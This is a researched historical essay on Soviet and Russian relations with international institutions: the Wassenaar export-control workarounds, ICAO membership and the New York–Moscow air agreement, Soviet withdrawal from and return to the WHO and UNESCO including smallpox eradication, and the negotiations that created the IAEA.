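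In May 2025, all 27 EU governments told the Commission that they had committed, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission treated this as enough legal basis to add the items, although Wassenaar had not adopted them. Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) describes this as a way around Russia's blocking of new controls at Wassenaar. The new EU controls took effect in November 2025 and covered quantum computers, cryogenic cooling systems and some chipmaking equipment. Britain scheduled similar regulations for December, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025).

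The EU used the same method again in 2026. Its new list combines Wassenaar's 2025 decisions with further commitments by EU governments and covers more chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The list took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

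This coordination resembles COCOM in membership, but no government can veto another's exports. Replacing Wassenaar would be harder, because many countries base their national controls on its lists. States outside it, such as Singapore and Israel, have adopted similar controls. CSIS also reports that European governments are wary of a new body that would openly target China, and that trying to exclude Russia could alienate other members, which include India and Turkey.

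## How did aviation manage without the Soviet Union in ICAO?

While COCOM's members were restricting what the Soviet Union could buy, several of them also wanted their airlines to fly there. The Soviet Union did not attend the 1944 conference that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and joined only in 1970. Until then, they had no common rules for these flights, and each government negotiated separately with Moscow.

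### What the Chicago Convention created

The Chicago Convention, signed on 7 December 1944, begins with the rule that every state has complete sovereignty over the air above its territory. A foreign airline therefore needs that state's permission to run a scheduled service there. The convention also set up ICAO. Each member has one vote in the Assembly, and an elected Council adopts technical standards. A member that does not follow a standard must tell ICAO how its practice differs.

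Under these standards, the crew of a flight from Paris to Prague can use the same radio procedures in both countries and read the weather reports at both ends. Officials in Prague accept the crew's French licences if they meet ICAO's minimum requirements. But the standards do not entitle a French airline to fly the route or sell tickets for it. France and Czechoslovakia have to agree on that separately.

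At Chicago, the Americans wanted airlines to compete freely, while the British wanted an international authority to limit competition. In 1946 the two governments compromised in a bilateral agreement in Bermuda, and other ICAO members used it as a model.

### The delegation that turned back

The Soviet Union at first seemed likely to take part. After talks in the summer of 1944, Secretary of State Hull said both governments favoured an international authority with consultative and technical functions, according to Papers Past's *American Victory*. But the Soviets did not want foreign aircraft in their airspace. On 1 August they proposed a route from Washington to Moscow on which an American airline would fly as far as Cairo and a Soviet one would carry the passengers from there (Takada, 2010, *The Soviet Attitude in the Creation of the Postwar Aviation Order*). Adolf Berle, who ran the American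 side of the talks, began to think the conference could reach agreement only without the Soviet Union.

On 19 October the Soviet government complained that neutral countries would attend the conference and that it had not received a draft agreement. It still sent Washington its delegation's travel dates on 24 October, but withdrew from the conference two days later. Its six delegates got as far as Canada before flying home. Time reported that they were in Winnipeg, while the Gisborne Herald's *Bilateral Talks* (1944) reported that they were in Edmonton.

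Moscow's stated reason was the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which it considered hostile. It had a real grievance against Spain, whose dictator, Francisco Franco, had sent about 45,000 volunteers to fight on the eastern front. Andrei Vyshinsky, a senior Soviet diplomat, told George Kennan, then at the American embassy, that he had only recently learned that the three countries would attend. But Washington had sent its invitation on 11 September, according to ICAO's *Invitation of the United States of America to the Conference*, and ICAO's published list of recipients includes the neutral nations of Europe and Asia.

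Later events make the stated reason even less convincing. In May 1947 ICAO's first Assembly adopted an amendment intended to shut out Franco's Spain, as the United Nations had asked, but the Soviet Union still did not join. It joined in 1970, when Franco was still in power and Spain was a member.

The usual alternative explanation is that Moscow feared American dominance. *The Skies that Bind* (Nicklin, 2009), a master's thesis on aviation in communist Europe, cites the scholar Betsy Gidwitz for this view. The United States had the most aircraft and the greatest capacity to build more, so Moscow expected it to shape the rules, and Soviet participation would have made those rules look more legitimate. Takada gives more weight to the Soviet policy of closed airspace and to a wish to stay out of the quarrel between Washington and London. The explanations are compatible, since the Americans had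 called the conference to open airspace. Neither Nicklin nor Takada cites a Soviet record explaining why the government recalled its delegates.

The conference delegates put the right to fly over a country or land there to refuel in a separate agreement, which the Soviet Union never joined. If Moscow feared having to open its airspace, the fear was unfounded, because it could have signed the main convention and kept its airspace closed. It could also have found many allies against the American plan for free competition.

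### Writing the rules route by route

ICAO members could base their air agreements on what they had settled at Chicago. The *Air Transport Agreement* (U.S. Statutes at Large, 1946) between the United States and Czechoslovakia opens by referring to a standard form that the Chicago conference had recommended. Because the Soviet Union was not a member, an agreement with it had to cover technical matters that ICAO would otherwise have settled.

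Moscow signed its first postwar aviation agreements with Czechoslovakia and Poland in 1946, but foreign airlines didn't fly regularly to Soviet cities until Poland's began in 1955 and Finland's in 1956. Stalin's death had eased relations by then, and Soviet airliners were becoming good enough to compete with Western ones. Some governments allowed flights without a formal agreement. By 1949 Britain was letting the Polish airline cross western Germany in return for two courier flights a week to Warsaw.

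The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for years over an air service between New York and Moscow. According to Nicklin, they were close to a deal when the Berlin crisis of 1961 intervened. They signed an agreement in Washington on 4 November 1966. The text, in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1972), consists of a main agreement and a supplementary one on safety.

| Matter | Between two ICAO members | New York–Moscow, 1966 |
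|---|---|---|
| Route and airlines | Bilateral agreement | Bilateral agreement naming Pan American (Pan Am) and Aeroflot |
| Radio, navigation and weather services | ICAO standards | Supplementary agreement |
| Aircraft and crew certificates | Valid if they meet ICAO's minimum standards | Valid if they meet "mutually agreed standards" in general international use |
| Accidents | Convention and ICAO standards | Investigation by the country where the accident happens, with observers from the other |
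| Fares | Usually set through the airlines' association, IATA, with government approval | Set by the two airlines, with government approval |

Fares were a particular concern because Aeroflot did not belong to IATA and, as a state enterprise, did not need to make a profit. It could have undercut Pan Am indefinitely. The agreement therefore required fares to take account of operating costs, a reasonable profit and what other airlines charged.

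The two governments also agreed on details that had little to do with ICAO. Aircraft would normally enter Soviet airspace at Ventspils, on the Latvian coast, and American airspace at Nantucket, Massachusetts, and the governments named alternate airports. Each airline could obtain visas for up to forty crews and station eight employees in the other country. Pan Am would pay no more for airport services in Moscow than Aeroflot paid for similar services in New York. Either government could suspend the flights on thirty days' notice if circumstances beyond its control kept its own airline from flying, or immediately in an emergency.

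Some technical problems remained after the governments signed the agreement. According to JPB Transconsulting's *Pan Am Series*, Soviet airliners turned out in 1967 to be too noisy for American limits, to lack some electronic equipment and to fly too fast for the holding patterns at US airports. The governments amended the agreement in May 1968, and Aeroflot's first scheduled flight reached New York on 15 July in a newer aircraft, the Il-62. Harris, in *Aeroflot and Pan Am*, calls the route an early turn toward détente. The service continued even after Soviet-led armies invaded Czechoslovakia, five weeks after that first flight.

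### Two allies inside, and an American embargo

Czechoslovakia and Poland attended the Chicago conference before communists controlled their governments, and both stayed in ICAO afterwards. Poland left the International Monetary Fund in 1950, and Czechoslovakia lost its membership after refusing to supply data. ICAO made no comparable demands and had no authority over a member's economy outside aviation. Its standards also helped the Czechoslovak airline fly to profitable destinations such as Paris and Amsterdam.

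The convention could even help a communist government resist Washington. In July 1946 Poland insisted that unscheduled American civil flights get its approval before crossing its airspace. American military officials wanted the State Department to protest that this broke the Chicago rules. A State Department official replied that the convention let countries require special permission for safety reasons, and Acting Secretary of State Dean Acheson pointed out that it was not yet in force.

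American policy restricted these airlines more than ICAO membership helped them. In January 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still had no overriding objection to selling Moscow 50 to 100 Constellation airliners, preferably in exchange for an air agreement. Over the next year, Washington turned against such sales and pressed its allies to limit aircraft exports and routes. The Office of the Historian's *Civil aviation policy of the United States toward the Soviet Union* lists telegrams on the subject to embassies in Italy, France and the Netherlands in the spring of 1948. Airlines in Eastern Europe turned to Soviet aircraft instead. Nicklin argues that this tied them more closely to Moscow and gave Soviet manufacturers a larger market, the opposite of what the Americans wanted.

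The Soviet Union also limited Western flights. In November 1945 the State Department was still trying to find out which Soviet authority could let American airliners cross Soviet-occupied territory (telegram published by the Office of the Historian, 1945).

Soviet technical practice nevertheless stayed close to ICAO's. In 1948, according to Nicklin, the American embassy in Prague reported only a few differences. When the bloc began adapting its air traffic control to Western systems in the 1970s, its equipment was often older but worked in much the same way. Pilots everywhere need runway lights, weather reports and a clear radio channel, so Moscow had little ideological reason to do things differently. It never built a rival to ICAO, though it later set up a rival organization for communications satellites. The closest equivalent in aviation was the Berlin Agreement of 1965, under which the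 bloc's airlines shared maintenance and settled accounts, but it set no technical standards.

### Why Moscow joined in 1970

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union's reasons for staying out had weakened. Aeroflot was expanding abroad with competitive aircraft, and after two decades it was clear that ICAO was not simply an instrument of American policy. Among the Soviet Union's allies, Romania joined in 1965, Bulgaria in 1967 and Hungary in 1969.

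Hijacking was probably the most immediate reason the Soviet Union joined. Nicklin cites an October 1970 *New York Times* report that Moscow had stayed out mainly because of the cost of replacing equipment to meet ICAO standards, and that hijackings now mattered more. On 15 October, the day the Soviet Union deposited its accession, two hijackers forced an Aeroflot plane to Turkey and killed a flight attendant. Moscow had already decided to join, but the attack showed why it wanted other countries to prosecute or return hijackers. In December it signed the Hague Convention on hijacking, which ICAO had prepared.

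The Soviet Union could join easily because the Chicago Convention lets any wartime member of the Allied coalition accede by notification. Existing members could not vote on its entry or attach conditions, as the International Monetary Fund could with latecomers. The Soviet Union became ICAO's 120th member on 14 November 1970, thirty days after its notification.

The Soviet Union made two declarations, recorded in the United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1971). It called the convention's definition of territory outdated because the definition included protectorates and mandates, and it called the membership rules discriminatory because they kept some states out. Neither declaration changed the convention, and East Germany remained outside until 1990.

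On 30 October, before its membership took effect, Moscow asked ICAO to adopt Russian as a working language. The Assembly agreed the following summer and gave Russian the same standing as English, French and Spanish. According to ICAO's *The second official emblem*, this encouraged Soviet specialists to work for the organization, and Soviet experts published more than fifty articles in its magazine within a few years. ICAO also added its Cyrillic initials to its emblem.

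### What the absence cost

The most obvious problem for Western airlines was the detour around Siberia. British aircraft bound for Japan had to fly over the Arctic to Alaska. Japanese officials expected a Siberian route to cut the journey between Tokyo and London from seventeen hours to twelve and a half. But ICAO's rules allowed the Soviet Union to close its airspace, so earlier membership might have changed nothing. The Soviet Union began to open the route before it joined ICAO. In 1966 it gave Japan a corridor 7,600 kilometres long and 20 kilometres wide, with only two cities where an aircraft in trouble could land. French, British, Dutch and Scandinavian airlines had permission to use Siberian airspace by 1970.

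Soviet absence did cause some smaller problems. The Soviet Union and each new partner had to negotiate technical rules that ICAO members already shared, and Aeroflot ran into foreign requirements late, as in New York in 1967. These problems mattered little before 1955, when Moscow wanted almost no foreign flights, but they mattered more as Aeroflot expanded. *The World's Largest Airline* argues that Aeroflot learned corporate practice by operating in the American market, which suggests that starting late also hurt it commercially.

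The Soviet Union probably lost more from its absence than the West did. For 26 years it had no vote on the standards that its airline increasingly had to meet abroad. The West lost Soviet expertise and some convenience, but ICAO could do most of its work without a country that few foreign airlines could enter.

### Flight 007 and the Council seat

ICAO membership did not protect the New York–Moscow route from politics. Pan Am stopped flying it in 1978 as part of a cutback in European services, according to JPB Transconsulting. NZPA-Reuter's *Flights to resume* reports that the remaining service was reduced in early 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, and stopped in December 1981, after martial law in Poland. Both cuts were American sanctions against Aeroflot. When flights resumed in April 1986, each airline could operate up to four flights a week, according to the Los Angeles Times'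 *U.S., Soviets Agree to Resume Direct Air Service in April*.

Soviet membership was tested hardest on 1 September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution on the attack but had no veto in ICAO, whose Council ordered an inquiry and in March 1984 condemned the use of force. The investigators did not have the flight recorders, which the Soviets had secretly recovered. Russia handed them over after the Cold War, and a second inquiry concluded in 1993 that the crew had failed to notice that the autopilot was not following the planned route.

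The Soviet Union stayed in ICAO throughout. In May 1984 the Assembly unanimously adopted Article 3 *bis*, an amendment to the convention requiring states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, though it did not take effect until 1998. In 1985 the Soviet Union, the United States and Japan agreed to connect their air traffic control centres across the North Pacific. Technical work therefore continued while relations were very bad.

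Russia inherited the Soviet place in ICAO, including a seat on the Council. It lost the seat in October 2022, seven months after invading Ukraine, when it won 80 votes and needed 86. Many governments were also angry that Russia had re-registered hundreds of leased foreign aircraft to keep them flying. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken Article 3 *bis* in the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice. In September 2025 it again failed to win a Council seat, so in 2026 it is still a member of ICAO but has no vote in the Council, which adopts the standards. The next regular election is due in 2028.

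## Why did the Soviet bloc leave the WHO and UNESCO and then return?

The Soviet Union stayed out of ICAO until 1970, but it helped to found the World Health Organization (WHO). It announced in February 1949 that it was leaving the WHO, and its delegates returned to the annual assembly in 1957. It boycotted the founding of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, but joined in 1954. Stalin's death in 1953 helps to explain why the Soviet Union joined UNESCO and returned to the WHO, but not why it had left the WHO or why returning was so easy.

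### The complaints of 1949

An international conference in New York adopted the WHO's constitution in July 1946. While governments ratified it, a commission of eighteen states, including the Soviet Union and Ukraine, ran international health work for almost two years. The permanent organization was established in April 1948. Each member had one vote in the World Health Assembly, and none had a veto. The Assembly decided important questions by a two-thirds majority and the rest by a simple majority.

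Ten months later, the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Belorussia sent identical telegrams to the director-general, the Canadian psychiatrist Brock Chisholm. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Walks Out of Health Organisation* (1949), they complained of "swollen administrative machinery", of expenses too heavy for members to bear, and of the WHO's unsatisfactory work on controlling disease and spreading medical knowledge. Another press report, *Soviet Walks Out of the World Health Organisation of the United Nations*, records Chisholm's answer that it was too early to judge an organization with only a few months' work behind it.

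The complaint about costs is hard to take at face value. The three republics owed £87,500 towards that year's budget of about £1 million, but the newspaper's source in Geneva reported that Moscow had never paid anything. The unpaid bill may still have been a reason to leave.

The complaint about supplies was better founded. Eastern Europe's hospitals were in ruins, and its governments wanted to make their own penicillin because they otherwise had to buy it with scarce Western currency. *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* (Barber, 2024) describes a meeting in January 1949 at which the WHO planned new or modernized factories with Czechoslovakia, Poland, Yugoslavia, Ukraine and Belorussia. The plans stopped when the United States refused export licences for the extractors the factories needed. The refusal was part of American export controls, which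 the allies were then extending into COCOM.

At the second Assembly, in Rome that June, Poland attacked countries that kept the manufacture of antibiotics secret. The Assembly passed a resolution against withholding such information but condemned no one by name. The Czechoslovak health minister, Josef Plojhar, said his country needed to solve its health problems more urgently "than to receive good advice". According to a Hungarian doctor's memoir, Plojhar asked why the United States had delivered only half of a penicillin plant that Prague had bought, and an American replied that a country that turned socialist would get nothing. The minutes do not contain that exchange, but they do show the American delegate dismissing a claim about missing equipment, so the grievance was real even if the memoir embellished the conversation.

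In History of Medicine in Ireland's *The Establishment of the World Health Organization* (2017), the historian Dora Vargha warns against assuming that the departures followed a Soviet plan. Hungary's minister complained in Rome that other members denied visas to Hungarian medical fellows, but he also asked the Assembly to fix whatever had made the Soviet Union leave. He did not sound as if Hungary was about to leave too. Bulgaria gave notice in November 1949, and Romania, Albania, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland followed in 1950.

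That sequence still suggests that Moscow led the withdrawals. Its allies had their own complaints, but El Salvador also supported Poland's attack on secrecy and stayed. Barber treats the dispute over technology as the main cause, which fits Poland's notice of withdrawal much better than it fits the Soviet telegram. Domestic politics probably mattered too for the Soviet Union. In 1947 the authorities put two cancer researchers before a "court of honour" for sharing their work with Americans, and imprisoned Vasily Parin, the medical official who took their manuscript to the United States. The connection with the WHO is circumstantial, but an agency for exchanging medical knowledge was an awkward place for a Soviet doctor in 1949, and Moscow had little influence there to lose.

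### Members that could not resign

Chisholm refused to accept the resignations because the WHO's constitution had no withdrawal clause. Its drafters had deliberately left one out because they thought a campaign against disease had to cover the whole world. Only the United States had a right to leave, which Congress had reserved when it approved membership in June 1948 and the other members had accepted. The country had to give one year's notice and meet its financial obligations for the current year.

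The WHO therefore continued to count the departed states as members. United Nations' *The World Health Organization (WHO)*, a yearbook chapter covering 1949, still lists the Soviet Union, Ukraine, Belorussia and Bulgaria among 68 members. The Assembly of May 1950 declined to accept the withdrawal notices and asked the governments to reconsider, according to the journal summary *World Health Organization* (1950). The Assembly added that it would always welcome their cooperation and that no further action was desirable for the moment. These states became known as "inactive members".

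Inactive membership allowed the Soviet Union and the WHO to disagree about whether the Soviet Union had legally left. Moscow considered itself out and sent neither money nor delegates, while the WHO still counted it as a member and assessed its dues every year. When relations improved, a government could return by resuming participation and settling its unpaid dues, without reapplying or winning an admission vote.

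The bill for unpaid contributions had reached about $3.7 million by July 1955, when a Soviet delegate told the UN Economic and Social Council that his government would return, according to the press report *World Health Organisation*. In May 1956, the Assembly decided that returning states had to pay in full for the years in which they had taken part and 5 percent of their assessment for the others, according to a later summary also called *World Health Organization*. For example, a country assessed at $500,000 a year, with one active year unpaid and seven inactive ones, would have owed $675,000 instead of $4 million.

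The discount was a little unfair to states that had paid throughout, but demanding full arrears would have given Moscow a reason to stay away, and the WHO had not spent money serving the absent countries. Delegations from the Soviet Union, Poland, Bulgaria and Albania attended the Assembly of May 1957 (United Nations, *The World Health Organization (WHO)*, 1957 yearbook). Hungary did not return until 1963, and Ukraine and Belorussia did not resume active membership until after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

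An interview with the Brazilian scholar Deisy Ventura, *Covid-19 as an issue of memory, truth, and justice*, credits Chisholm's successor, the Brazilian Marcolino Candau, with bringing the bloc back to the WHO. Candau may have eased the return by helping with the terms, but the decision depended on the new leadership in Moscow. The Soviet Union joined UNESCO and the International Labour Organization in the spring of 1954, and the CIA chronology *Recent Communist 'Conciliatory' Gestures and Exchanges* lists both moves among the signs of a wider change in Soviet tactics.

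### Smallpox

While the bloc was away, the WHO moved closer to American views of public health, according to *Health systems frameworks in their political context*. Its largest project was a malaria eradication campaign, launched in 1955 and heavily supported by the United States. When the Soviet Union returned, it proposed a campaign to eradicate smallpox.

In 1958 the Assembly met in Minneapolis at the invitation of the American government. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox, which killed up to about a third of those who caught its severe form. He argued that eradication was feasible because the virus had no animal host, a vaccine existed, and the Soviet Union had ended local transmission in the 1930s across a huge territory with poor roads. The Soviet Union also stood to benefit, because travellers kept bringing the disease in from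 Asia. It offered 25 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which survived heat far better than the liquid kind. The Assembly endorsed eradication in 1959.

For several years little came of it. The malaria campaign absorbed the money and staff, and Candau doubted that anyone could eradicate smallpox. Soviet delegates complained at one Assembly after another about the lack of progress. Several countries in Asia and Africa began mass vaccination, often with Soviet vaccine, but the disease persisted wherever health services missed people or recorded vaccinating more people than they had.

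American policy changed in 1965. President Lyndon Johnson announced support for worldwide smallpox eradication that May, and in November his administration agreed to pay for a campaign against smallpox and measles in West and Central Africa. With both superpowers in favour, the 1966 Assembly approved a special budget of about $2.4 million for 1967, though it passed by only two votes because many members disliked the cost. Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist from the US Communicable Disease Center, took charge of the programme in Geneva. He later wrote that Candau had expected it to fail and had insisted on an American so that Washington would share the blame.

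The intensified programme began in 1967, when smallpox was still infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. Over time, health workers learned to find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, which stopped transmission even where many others were unvaccinated. An American company's two-pronged needle let them vaccinate about four times as many people with each vial. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta tested specimens for the WHO.

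The Soviet Union gave about 1.4 billion doses of smallpox vaccine between 1958 and 1979, much of it directly to governments such as India's. The United States gave about 190 million, along with a large share of the money and field staff. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, during a war with Ethiopia in which Moscow and Washington were changing sides. The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated on 8 May 1980, less than five months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

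No other Cold War institution offers a clearer case than the WHO of useful work that continued while relations were bad. The Soviet return helped make smallpox eradication possible. Moscow could have sent vaccine to India without belonging to the WHO, but it had to be a member to put eradication on the agenda and keep embarrassing the organization for neglecting it. American officials showed little interest of their own until 1965, but the Soviet campaign achieved too little before American money and organization arrived. WHO (2026), a statement regretting the American withdrawal, lists smallpox among the achievements to which the United States contributed, and any fair account must also credit the Soviet Union.

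Smallpox also suited cooperation unusually well. Neither country lost anything if the other succeeded, the work took place mostly in third countries, and anyone could see whether the disease was still there. Even so, the cooperation did not make Moscow open with the WHO. In 1971 smallpox infected ten people in the Soviet port of Aralsk and killed three. The authorities sealed off the town and did not report the outbreak, which became widely known only in 2002. The Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon while helping to eradicate the disease, and some experts suspect that a weapons test caused the outbreak.

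### What Moscow wanted from UNESCO

UNESCO had no such common enemy. The Soviet Union refused to attend the London conference where governments wrote its constitution in November 1945, arguing that the new UN should set up the agency through its own Economic and Social Council. It also distrusted UNESCO's purpose, because an organization meant to shape ideas threatened a communist government more than one that set standards for runways. Poland and Czechoslovakia joined anyway, and Hungary followed in 1948. All three withdrew in December 1952, during the Korean War, complaining that the United States had turned UNESCO into an instrument of American policy. UNESCO had also admitted Franco's Spain that autumn.

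They resumed their membership in the spring of 1954, when the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Belorussia joined, according to *United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (1954). Any UN member could join UNESCO by accepting its constitution, so Moscow needed nobody's consent, as was also the case when it later joined ICAO. Physics Today's *Soviet Union Joins Unesco* (1954) noted that Moscow had refused to join for more than eight years.

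Unlike the WHO, UNESCO responded to the departures by adding a withdrawal clause to its constitution in 1954. Under the clause, a member that gives notice leaves at the end of the following calendar year.

| | WHO | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet position at the founding | Founding member | Absent by choice |
| Soviet absence | 1949–57, as an inactive member | Until 1954 |
| Allies that left | Six, in 1949–50 | Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, in 1952 |
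| Right to withdraw | None, apart from the American reservation | Since 1954, after notice |

Moscow can't have expected to control UNESCO. In June 1955 the agency had 73 members, according to a UNESCO report to the Council of Europe's assembly (PACE (1955)), and six of them belonged to the Soviet bloc. Membership gave Moscow a platform for Khrushchev's theme of peaceful coexistence, an audience in Asia, contact with Western science and posts in the secretariat. *70th Anniversary of Ukraine in UNESCO*, published in the Ukrainian magazine The Gaze, stresses the ideological use of the platform. The magazine is hardly a neutral judge of Soviet motives, but Soviet delegates did spend much of their time on disarmament and colonialism, on which they could hope for support beyond their own bloc.

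That support grew as empires broke up. Nineteen African states joined in the 1960s, according to *History of UNESCO*. Each member had one vote, so the new members from Africa and Asia could outvote the West. They often voted with the Soviet bloc on colonial rule, Israel and the power of Western media, though they did not take orders from Moscow.

### Why the United States and Britain left

UNESCO's sharpest quarrel of the 1970s was over news. A few Western agencies supplied most of the world's foreign reporting, and many developing countries wanted a "new world information and communication order" that would give them more control over what others reported about them. The Soviet bloc pressed for a declaration making governments responsible for their media's conduct. Western delegates saw this as a licence for censorship and got the clause removed from the text UNESCO adopted in 1978, but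 the wider argument continued under the director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal.

In December 1983 the Reagan administration gave notice that the United States would leave UNESCO, accusing it of politicizing its work, being hostile to a free press and free markets, and letting its budget grow unchecked. The United States paid a quarter of that budget and had one of about 160 votes. It left at the end of 1984, and Britain followed a year later with similar complaints, especially about management. Critics pointed out that the West had already won the main argument over the media declaration, and that American scientists valued much of UNESCO's other work. American auditors, however, found serious weaknesses in how M'Bow ran the agency.

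These complaints were much like those in the Soviet telegram of 1949. In both cases, a great power was outvoted in an organization where it had no veto, and it objected to the organization's politics and to its own dues. The Soviet Union had helped to intensify the dispute, but decolonization would have created the majority that Washington resented even if Moscow had stayed outside. UNESCO lost about 30 percent of its income and cut its programmes, but it survived. Britain returned in 1997 and the United States in 2003.

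The United States left UNESCO again at the end of 2018, rejoined in 2023, and in July 2025 announced another withdrawal, effective 31 December 2026. President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2025, and his administration declared it complete on 22 January 2026 (KFF, *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*, 2026). According to Fletcher's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (2026), the WHO's director-general disputes this because the United States has not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, and so has not met the condition for withdrawal that Congress set in 1948.

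Argentina, which has no such reservation, also announced its departure. In May 2026 the Assembly responded with the same wording it had used for the Soviet bloc in 1950, according to BSS's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter* (2026). Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* reported that member states agreed that same week to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if about $280 million remains unpaid.

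## How did the Soviet Union come to co-found the IAEA?

The Soviet Union entered talks on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1955, before the agency's founding text was settled. By contrast, when it joined UNESCO in 1954, it accepted a constitution that other governments had written nine years earlier. The IAEA, which began work in Vienna in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Western governments wrote the first draft of its statute, and the Soviet Union won only modest changes. It could accept the result because membership required very little of it, whereas the American plan it had refused to support in 1946 would have required a great deal.

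### The Baruch Plan

In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed with the United States and Britain to set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented his government's plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. He drew on an official report that had reached a radical conclusion: inspectors could not adequately police dangerous nuclear plants if national governments continued to run them. His plan had three main parts:

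- An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, including the supply of uranium, and would license and inspect the rest.
- The United States would stop making bombs and destroy its stock once these controls were working.
- Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no great power could veto it.

Andrei Gromyko replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. Governments would first sign a convention banning nuclear weapons, then destroy all existing ones within three months of the convention taking effect, and organize controls only after that.

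Each plan ordered its steps so that the other side bore the risk. Under the American plan, foreign officials would have surveyed Soviet uranium and run Soviet plants while the United States still had its bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its main advantage over a much larger Soviet army in return for a promise that nobody could yet check. Baruch's attack on the veto made the American plan even harder for Moscow to accept, because Moscow had only just secured the veto in the UN Charter.

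The Soviet position did move a little. In a November 1946 cable from Stalin's files, collected in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for ignoring international control. He suggested adding inspection bodies linked to the Security Council, and Stalin agreed. In June 1947 Moscow proposed reports and inspections for national nuclear programmes, including its own and the American one. The United States and its allies rejected the proposal as inadequate. The commission had already approved Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council without Soviet consent.

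A different order of steps would probably not have saved the talks. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. The Americans were also protecting their lead. In the summer of 1946 Congress barred sharing nuclear information, even for industrial use, until effective international controls existed. According to Fischer's history of the IAEA's first forty years, the United States, Britain and Canada for several years bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. The commission stopped work in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

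### Atoms for Peace

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan, soon known as Atoms for Peace, in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The nuclear powers would each give an international agency some uranium and fissile material (the kinds of uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction). The agency would guard this stock and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity, gradually moving material from bombs to civilian uses. Eisenhower argued that governments could start before agreeing on worldwide inspection.

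Moscow again wanted to deal with weapons first. The U.S. State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956) records that in January 1954 the Soviet government agreed to talks on condition that every second meeting be about a ban on using nuclear weapons. In an April memorandum to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, Molotov mostly ignored an American outline of the agency and repeated the demand for a ban.

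The memorandum also made a sound technical objection. A reactor that generates electricity can also produce plutonium, so an agency that spread reactors around the world could increase the supply of bomb material. Gerard Smith, Dulles's adviser on atomic affairs, later recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov was the better informed of the two. When the Soviets asked how Washington would prevent the problem, the Americans could only answer that "ways could be found". Eisenhower had hoped to postpone the question of inspection, but Molotov's objection made it hard to avoid.

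### A Western draft

In May 1954 the United States told Moscow that it would go ahead with the agency without Soviet participation if necessary. It began drafting a statute with Britain and Canada, then brought in France and four uranium producers: Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal. These eight governments planned to agree on the statute, set up the agency and only then invite others to join, though Washington kept telling Moscow that it was welcome to take part.

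It looked as though the Soviet Union might not take part, and the Americans saw little point in locking up their own nuclear material in an international bank if the Soviets gave nothing from their stockpile. They began to favour a clearing house instead, which would match countries needing nuclear supplies with countries willing to provide them.

The Soviet government softened its position that autumn. In November 1954 Andrei Vyshinsky told a UN committee that joining an atomic agency no longer depended on a prior promise not to use nuclear weapons. The record of his speech, in the United Nations' *International co-operation in developing the peaceful uses of atomic energy*, also lists his other conditions: that no state or group have a privileged position that let it impose its will on others, and that the agency be tied to the Security Council.

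On 18 July 1955 the Soviet government agreed to join the negotiations and offered the future agency 50 kilograms of fissile material. The Americans sent Moscow the eight-nation draft eleven days later. In July the Soviet government still wanted an agency that would mainly give advice and arrange deals. By October it accepted that the agency could hold nuclear material and send out inspectors, and said the Western draft could serve as a basis if amended. American officials thought a technical meeting on safeguards in Geneva in August might have helped change the Soviet position.

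Moscow also proposed a meeting of experts to work on the text. To keep the initiative, Washington issued its own invitations in October to the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. It also had reason to widen the group because many UN members had complained that eight governments were writing rules for everyone.

Moscow stopped holding out partly because of the thaw after Stalin's death. Fischer thinks such an agreement would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years. The American decision to proceed without Moscow also mattered. James Wadsworth, who led the American delegation in 1956, believed the Soviets had accepted that there would be an agency and did not want to oppose something in which most countries placed hope. Staying out would also have left the United States to lead civilian nuclear cooperation alone.

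### Twelve nations in Washington

The enlarged group met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, distinguish three texts: the eight-nation draft of August 1955, the twelve-nation draft of April 1956 and the final statute of October 1956. The Soviet Union therefore missed the first round of drafting but took part in the other two. It still had to work from American proposals, because the United States opened the Washington meeting with a comprehensive revision of the draft that became the main basis for the talks.

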